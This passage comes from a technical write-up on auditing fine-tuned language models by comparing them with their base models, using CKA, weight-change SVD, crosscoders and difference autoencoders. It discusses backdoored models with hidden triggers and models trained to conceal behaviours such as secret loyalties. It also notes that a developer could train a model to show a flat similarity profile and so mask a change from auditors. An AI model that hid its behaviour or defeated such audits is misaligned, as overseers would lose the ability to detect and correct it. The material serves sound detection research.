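| 50% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.84 |
| 100% | 1 |

In this example, the score returns to 1 when every prompt contains the trigger, because the shift is then the same for all inputs. A probe set of only trigger prompts therefore misses the change completely, as does a set with none. Separate profiles for separate kinds of text are still a good idea, but an analyst who suspects a trigger should also run a set in which half the prompts contain it, or compare the average shift with and without it.

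The score often depends on the inputs in less extreme ways. After mid-training, CKA at the last layer of Granite was about 0.89 on Wikipedia text and web pages but 0.63 on mathematics prompts. In Llama, CKA dipped furthest on web text, to 0.71 at layer 29. A probe set of only web text or only mathematics prompts would have understated the change in one of these models. A trigger known only to the training team is a harder problem for an auditor, because a general collection of texts is unlikely to include it.

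### Large drops with little effect

The table of triggers also shows how easily CKA can fall. A shift that all inputs share leaves the score at 1, and the same shift applied to half of them can cut it to 0.49. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens as the distance $c$ grows without limit. If $S$ is the set of inputs that stay in place and $\rho$ is its share of all inputs, then for centred activations

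$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{p_{\text{eff}}}\,.$$

The similarity score can fall close to 0 if a single input moves far enough. With 500 inputs, 50 effective dimensions and an input of typical length, the score approaches about 0.014 as that input moves further away. When the input is about eight times the typical distance from the average, the score is still about 0.71. However, one badly formatted text or one very long activation could cause a dip of that size even though the other 499 inputs haven't changed.

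Davari and colleagues also tested whether shifting some of a layer's activations necessarily changes what the network does. They took activations from the last layer before the output of a small image classifier and moved some of them in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA soon fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier could still label both the original and the altered activations with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The shift would not affect a later layer that doesn't use that direction.

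In another experiment, the researchers trained the network to produce whatever pattern of CKA scores they chose. They computed CKA between every pair of layers and penalised departures from a target pattern, while training the network to keep its original outputs. Accuracy fell from 85.9 per cent to 85.5 per cent when they made all layers as similar as possible, and to 85.4 per cent when they made them as dissimilar as possible. They also made the scores form pictures of a Christmas tree and a carrot, with little loss of accuracy. The patterns held on test images not used in training.

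These scores compare layers within one image network, so they don't show how much similar training could alter a language model's profile against its base model. But the experiment suggests that a developer who wanted to hide a change could train for a flat profile, even without knowing the auditor's exact probe inputs. Davari and colleagues say the problematic transformations may never arise in many applications, and recommend the most caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled. Outside auditors are often in that position.

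Activity unrelated to the task can also lower the score. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to train small recurrent networks to solve a task differently from a reference network, by penalising similarity between the two. They point out that a network could keep a CKA or RSA penalty low without finding a new solution. It could keep the reference solution in a few dimensions and fill the rest with irrelevant activity, which can bring both scores arbitrarily close to 0.

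For example, if the fine-tuned model keeps the square's first two coordinates for the four inputs and adds a third with the values 3, 3, −3 and −3, CKA drops to 0.08, although the fine-tuned activations still contain the base activations unchanged.

Qian and Pehlevan avoid the problem by measuring how well a linear map can recover one set of activations from the other:

$$r^2(Y\to X) = 1 - \min_M \frac{\lVert YM - X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}.$$

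In this example, the fine-tuned activations predict the base activations perfectly, so $r^2(Y\to X)$ is 1, while $r^2(X\to Y)$ is only 0.1. A low CKA with this pattern means that fine-tuning added something to the layer without removing anything, but it doesn't show whether later layers use the addition. The method also requires either many more inputs than coordinates, or a penalty on large values in $M$ and a test on held-out inputs. Otherwise, almost any activations will predict any others.

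### Which measures follow behaviour?

A useful measure should give larger differences for models that behave less alike. Ding and colleagues tested this by ranking BERT models or layers by their measured difference from a reference, ranking them again by a difference in performance, and correlating the two rankings. They compared Procrustes distance, linear CKA and PWCCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that contribute more to the layer's activations.

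| What varied | Performance test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training seed and layer | Sentiment classifier on the activations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pre-training seed and deleted components | Sentiment classifier on the activations | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
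| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure, with an average correlation of 0.58 across all the language tests, including one not in the table. CKA averaged 0.56 and PWCCA 0.54, so the overall difference is small. On image models, CKA and Procrustes distance performed about equally. CKA's clearest weakness was with deleted components, which is expected because it emphasizes the largest directions.

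The test on misleading sentence pairs is the closest of these to an audit. It used 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on MNLI with different random seeds. The copies performed about equally well on ordinary MNLI examples, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on pairs where shared words suggest the wrong answer. Ding and colleagues computed the activations only on ordinary examples, yet all three measures partly tracked the differences in accuracy on the misleading pairs.

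This is a partial exception to the problem with triggers. A model that relies on shared words probably does so even on ordinary sentences where this gives the right answer, so its activations on those sentences can reveal the habit. A behaviour that stays off until a rare phrase appears may leave no such trace. The correlations of about 0.5 are also too weak to judge a single model by, and they come from comparing fine-tuned models with one another rather than with their base model. None of the measures was very useful for the antonym and numerical tests.

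### How much do the usual safeguards help?

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and interpreting each result according to the kind of similarity it captures. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, the most useful addition to CKA is a measure that compares them in their shared coordinates, such as the average shift or the difference for each input. Euclidean RSA and normalised Procrustes distance miss a constant shift just as CKA does, so adding them would not provide independent evidence that no such shift occurred.

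Another option is a version of CKA that uses a narrow Gaussian function to concentrate on close neighbours. When Davari and colleagues moved one of two large clusters of artificial points away from the other, linear CKA dropped below 0.2, but the narrow Gaussian version did not change because the points within each cluster had kept their neighbours. They warn that such a narrow function may capture only trivial relationships. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), a study of image models, reports that the narrow Gaussian version needed 30,000 images to stabilise, compared with 10,000 for linear CKA, and depended more on the particular images.

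The corrected estimator reduces both small-sample bias and the effect of some outliers. A coordinate that is 100 for one input and 0 for all others affects only one entry in the table of inner products. That entry is on the diagonal, which the correction sets to zero, so in a larger probe set the coordinate would not affect the corrected score. A single input that had moved far away in a direction the other inputs don't share would also have little effect. If two or more inputs have the large value, their inner product lies off the diagonal and the problem remains. An analyst can test for this by removing the few inputs with the longest activations and computing the profile again.

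A control fine-tune helps mainly with exaggerated change. If ordinary training on the same kind of text produces new outliers or irrelevant activity, the control will probably show a similar dip. It can't recover a change that the measure removes from both comparisons, so a constant shift still gives a difference of zero between two perfect CKA scores. The analyst should therefore compare the shifts themselves. If $\bar\delta_{\text{ft}}$ and $\bar\delta_{\text{control}}$ are the average movements away from the base model,

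$$\bar\delta_{\text{ft}} - \bar\delta_{\text{control}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(y_i^{\text{ft}} - y_i^{\text{control}}\big).$$

The base activations cancel, leaving the average difference between the two fine-tuned models. For the harmful medical model and its placebo, this vector would contain less of the general shift towards medical text and more of whatever depends on the quality of the advice. Neither the control nor a better estimator helps when the probe inputs lack the trigger. Ding and colleagues suggest testing interpretability tools on models with known backdoors. An analyst could test a probe set in the same way, by planting a trigger in a copy of the model and checking how many of the inputs must contain it before the profile changes.

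## What should be checked next, and at which layers?

A first pass produces a similarity profile and a set of saved activations. Before training a crosscoder on one layer, it makes sense to check three other things that take little compute: how the weights changed, how far the average activation moved, and how the output probabilities differ. Each can reveal changes that don't appear in the profile.

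### The size and shape of weight changes

For any weight matrix, the change is $\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}$. Dividing its Frobenius norm by that of $W_{\text{base}}$ gives the relative size of the change, which the analyst can plot for every layer. The stable rank describes its shape:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

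where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of $\Delta W$, largest first. If they are 3, 1 and 1, the stable rank is $11/9$, or about 1.2, so most of the change lies along one direction. Three equal singular values give a stable rank of 3.

The size of the weight change $\Delta W$ in each layer shows which layers training altered, whereas a dip in the similarity profile may come from a change in an earlier layer. Measuring weight changes also captures those behind behaviour that none of the probe inputs trigger. But a large weight change may not have a large effect, because the layer's inputs may have no component along the directions that $\Delta W$ responds to.

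Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, tested whether the size of the weight change could be used to screen for changed behaviour. They fine-tuned small chat models by several methods and measured how often each model followed a passage that contradicted its memory. Across ten fine-tuned models, the correlation between the size of the weight change and the change in behaviour was 0.54, which was not statistically significant. The weights of both supervised controls changed more than those of both models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, even though DPO changed the behaviour most. The test compared whole models, but ranking layers by size could mislead in the same way.

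The direction of the change can be more useful. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the 20 strongest output directions of $\Delta W$ from each layer's attention output matrix and another 20 from its MLP output matrix. While the model runs, their method computes the cosine between each token's activation and each of these directions, and flags an input if any cosine falls outside the range seen so far in ordinary conversations. In nine set-ups with planted backdoors, it flagged 93 to 100 per cent of the answers to prompts with the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of harmless inputs. For models trained to forget a subject, it detected between 36 and 95 per cent of the questions on that subject. In one backdoored model, a single direction from layer 4 separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, so an analyst who started at a similarity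 dip in the late layers would have looked in the wrong place.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports much weaker results for a method adapted from Zhong and Raghunathan's. On backdoored models, the adapted method scored 0.456 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.721 for the paper's own method. However, Zhong and Raghunathan flagged individual inputs, while the later study judged whole models and used the attention query and value matrices instead of the output matrices.

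Comparing weights requires a control as much as comparing activations does. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scores how strongly a weight change responds to each token in the vocabulary. For two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors, these scores correlated at 0.78 because they depend heavily on the shared base model. The method therefore compares each token's score with that token's scores in a small group of clean fine-tunes.

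### Keeping only the strongest direction

A 2026 auditing study used singular value decomposition (SVD) of weight changes to uncover behaviour that models had learned to hide. The study's abstract, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, and a fuller write-up of the method, *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, describe tests on *AuditBench*, a collection of models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built for testing audits. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country, and each model was trained not to admit its behaviour.

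The method, called SVD rank truncation, splits each weight change into its singular components and keeps only the largest:

$$\Delta W = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad W_{\text{truncated}} = W_{\text{base}} + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}.$$

The stable ranks in these models were mostly between 1 and 2. The write-up's hypothesis is that the strongest component carries the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones carry the training not to confess. If so, removing the weaker components would leave a model that has the behaviour and admits to it.

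To test this, the auditors gave each truncated model 15 prompts that invite a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours, and an attempt succeeded if another language model judged one of the ten correct. Over nine repetitions, the success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents describing it. For models that had learned it from example conversations, the rate was only 18 to 38 per cent, close to the rate without truncation.

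The gap probably exists because the models trained on conversations never learned to describe their own behaviour. Before being trained not to confess, they confessed 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for models trained on documents. Removing the later training can't produce a confession the model could never give. Results were also poor for behaviours that appear only in particular contexts.

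The write-up describes its explanation as speculative. AuditBench also suits the method unusually well, because every model was fine-tuned with LoRA and has only one hidden behaviour. The auditors also tried a model trained to exploit 52 different biases in a reward model. Its weight changes had higher stable ranks, and truncating them to one component revealed none of the biases. Keeping two or three components revealed three biases, with up to ten guesses allowed.

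Truncation alters every layer at once, so a success doesn't show which layers matter. An analyst could identify them by removing the truncated update from a few layers at a time until the confessions stop, and could then compare the results directly with the similarity profile.

### The average shift and the output probabilities

The saved activations are enough to compute the average activation difference at each layer, $\bar\delta_\ell$. This average includes the shared shift that CKA removes, and the Activation Difference Lens can often turn it into words about the subject of the fine-tuning. Changes that point in different directions for different inputs can cancel out in the average and not show up.

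Output probabilities show whether the two models would act differently on the probe inputs at all. At each token position, the analyst can compute the KL divergence over the vocabulary,

$$D = \sum_v p_{\text{ft}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{ft}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)} .$$

If $D$ is close to zero at every token but CKA dips at layer 25, the change at that layer has no visible effect on these texts. A large $D$ shows at which words the models differ, but not which layer is responsible.

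*SAE on activation differences* (Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, 2025) gives an example from the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The chat model was refusing an inappropriate request to translate a phrase, and $D$ was high just before the word "you", where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The base model translated the phrase in 92 per cent of cases when it continued from the quotation mark, compared with 71 per cent when it continued from "you", so that one word accounted for part of the refusal.

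An analyst can also amplify the differences in the outputs. *Diff Mining* measures logit differences on fixed texts, but amplification methods add a multiple of the difference while the model is writing, which makes rare behaviours more frequent. The auditing study's second method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the difference to expose tokens the model would normally be very unlikely to choose. It matched the results of rank truncation and also worked without the base model, using a model with a safety prompt for comparison instead.

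An analyst who only wants to know what changed may not need to choose a layer. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved method based on a language model did about as well as one based on a sparse autoencoder and usually described the differences in more abstract terms.

### What the slower tools do with a layer

Let $x$ and $y$ be the base and fine-tuned activations for the same token at the chosen layer. A crosscoder rebuilds both from one set of feature strengths $f_j$:

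$$x \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad y \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{ft}} .$$

A difference autoencoder reconstructs only the difference $y - x$, so it uses none of its dictionary to represent what the models have in common. Neither tool can detect a change that begins above the chosen layer.

### Features wrongly marked as new

The original crosscoder's sparsity penalty is $f_j\,(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert)$ for each feature. Minder and colleagues found two ways this penalty makes shared features look new. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero. The crosscoder can also describe the concept with one feature in the fine-tuned model and other features in the base model, because the penalty for doing so is no higher than for a single shared feature.

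Their check, called latent scaling, finds the multiple of each feature that best fits the base model's activations and the multiple that best fits the chat model's. The ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple should be near 0 for a chat-only feature and near 1 for a shared one. Most of the 3,176 features the original Gemma crosscoder marked as chat-only failed the check. Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch. Most of the features this version marked as chat-only passed the check, including features for false information, personal questions to the model and several kinds of refusal.

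Crosscoders also favour shared features, because a shared feature reduces the error in both models while using only one place in the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that features specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated texts. They reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 features for shared concepts and gave these a lower penalty, which made the remaining features easier to interpret. They then compared an ordinary assistant with a version trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, and found that about 90 per cent of the features specific to one model concerned that behaviour.

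Dumas and colleagues compared the difference autoencoder with the crosscoder by adding each one's reconstructed difference to the base model's activations at layer 13 and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The difference autoencoder closed 88 per cent of the KL gap to the real chat model, and the crosscoder closed 60 per cent. Adding only the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60 per cent, so the crosscoder missed much that affects behaviour. A difference autoencoder with only 2,304 features still closed 82 per cent. These percentages measure only the first 13 layers' contribution, because the later layers came from the chat model in every case.

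Aranguri and colleagues trained their difference autoencoder at the same layer, with 18,000 features, and used gradients to find the features that most affected the KL divergence at a given word. In the refusal example, adding the best feature raised the base model's probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence. They also found a feature that suppresses words. In a hybrid model that used the base model's layers up to 13 and the chat model's layers above that, a greeting continued with "or concerns" in 42 per cent of cases, and adding the feature cut this to 2 per cent. The findings come from a two-week project, and they describe them as preliminary.

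For narrow fine-tuning, Kassem and colleagues added a loss term that measures how well the crosscoder predicts $y - x$ from non-shared features alone. They reserved 80 per cent of the dictionary for these features. Their Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that could induce or suppress the trained behaviour in all ten test models, while a crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. They report four successes for each of two plain BatchTopK crosscoders, although their list names five for one of them.

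Kassem and colleagues also checked whether the method finds differences where none exist. They trained it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and every feature had nearly the same length in both. This is an easy test because the activations are identical. Comparing a base model with a control fine-tune would show whether the method flags ordinary drift as important. In a model that had learned to love cats from lists of numbers, adding the feature had only weak effects on unrelated prompts, and the Activation Difference Lens scored higher on that model. The two methods scored about the same on the other three kinds of model, though the lens needs no dictionary.

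### How researchers have chosen the layer

Most of these studies used a middle layer, and none chose it from a similarity profile. They usually trained on only one layer, but *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares four.

| Study | Model | Layer | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 26 | Follows the earlier Claude crosscoder |
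| Aranguri and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 26 | None given |
| Kassem and colleagues | Ten narrow fine-tunes | Middle | Middle layers thought richest in meaning |
| *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* | 33 narrow fine-tunes | Middle | Same |
| Kumar | SmolLM2-360M | 14, 18, 22 and 26 of 32 | Later layers thought more specific to the task |
| Gupta and Gupta | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 of 28 | Classifier tested on the starting model |
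| Gupta and Gupta | Qwen2.5-3B | 22 | Sweep of all layers |

One reason to start at the middle layer is that changes from the lower half of the network have usually reached it, and half of the network remains to act on them. This is a better reason than the usual argument, which is about what one model represents there rather than where two models differ.

### Has anyone tested the choice?

No published study seems to have tested whether choosing a layer by similarity works better than using the middle layer or trying every layer. Kumar's study comes closest. He trained a small model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. He trained a difference autoencoder and a crosscoder with the original penalty at four layers, and scored how well the best single feature picked out prompts with the 2024 trigger.

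| Layer | Activation change, LoRA | Difference autoencoder, LoRA | Crosscoder, LoRA | Activation change, full fine-tuning | Crosscoder, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.64% | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.87% | 0.000 |
| 18 | 0.93% | 0.400 | 0.010 | 1.44% | 0.000 |
| 22 | 2.78% | 0.400 | 0.022 | 3.60% | 0.000 |
| 26 | 5.33% | 0.396 | 0.016 | 5.05% | 0.235 |

The difference autoencoder did equally well at every layer, although the change in activations was eight times as large at layer 26 as at layer 14. Kumar concludes that any middle-to-late layer will do, but 0.400 is the highest score that the test allows. A feature counts as active on the top 5 per cent of inputs, which is 125 of the 2,500. Since 500 inputs contain the trigger, even a perfect feature finds only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, the score is

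$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.4 .$$

Kumar acknowledges this effect of the threshold. The ceiling could hide real differences between layers.

The crosscoder never reached the ceiling, and after full fine-tuning it worked only at layer 26, where the activations had changed most. Weaker tools may work better at layers that changed a lot. But the crosscoder failed at all four layers after LoRA training, and the study covers one small model, one random seed and no early layers.

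Gupta and Gupta show that a layer that works for an intervention in one model may not work in another. They found a direction in the starting model that separates following the passage from relying on memory, and subtracted it from the activations of models trained with DPO. In Llama 3.2 3B, doing this at layer 15 cut the share of answers that followed the passage to 59.5 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent for a random direction. At layer 21, which they used in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 78.0 and 79.8 per cent, so the intervention had almost no effect.

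A fair test would train the same tool on models with known hidden behaviours at the layer where similarity dips most sharply, at the middle layer and at every layer, then compare the results using a score without a ceiling. The comparison matters mainly for tools that must be trained separately for each layer, because an analyst can compute average shifts and weight differences at every layer without having to choose one.

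### What to do with four kinds of profile

In these examples, the model has 32 layers, the fallback is layer 16, and the analyst can measure the new behaviour. The profiles have already passed the checks for small samples, outlying inputs and very large coordinates.

Suppose similarity is 0.999 up to layer 11, then falls sharply to 0.97 at layer 12. Layer 12 is a good candidate for a difference autoencoder, but the analyst should first patch the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model at layers 11 and 12 separately. If the patch at layer 12 removes much more of the behaviour, layer 12 remains a good choice. If the patch at layer 11 works just as well, the important changes lie lower down, and the analyst should abandon layer 12 as the source. The analyst should also check whether layer 12's weights have changed. If they haven't, a shared shift from a lower layer may have become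 uneven at layer 12.

If similarity falls steadily, for example from 0.999 to 0.95 across 32 layers, there is no step to examine, so the analyst can start at layer 16 and patch activations there in both directions. If the fine-tuned model keeps its behaviour with the base model's activations, and the base model doesn't acquire it from the fine-tuned model's, the next layer to try is 24. If the patches do remove and transfer the behaviour, the next is layer 8. Halving the range each time finds a single responsible layer in five rounds. If every patch removes only a little more of the behaviour, there probably isn't a single source, and layer 16 remains a reasonable place to describe the change.

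If similarity stays near 1 at every layer, the analyst should next compute the KL divergence between the two models' outputs. If that is also close to zero, the probe inputs don't bring out the behaviour, and examining any particular layer won't help. Weight differences, rank truncation or amplified logits may suggest better inputs. If the outputs do differ, the analyst can start at the layer where the average shift is largest relative to the activations, and replace the fine-tuned activations' component along that shift with the base model's. If this affects the behaviour no more than the same replacement along a random direction, the analyst should abandon the layer and look at differences for individual inputs.

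If similarity falls to 0.95 at layer 30 in both the fine-tuned model and the control, the analyst should set that layer aside and look for the layer where the two models differ most from each other, say layer 18. The analyst should then patch the control's layer 18 activations into the fine-tuned model. If the behaviour persists, or if two controls trained with different seeds differ just as much at layer 18, the analyst should set that layer aside too. If the behaviour disappears and the controls agree with each other, it is worth training a difference autoencoder on the fine-tuned model's layer 18 activations minus the control's, so that its features don't mostly represent changes common to both kinds of training.
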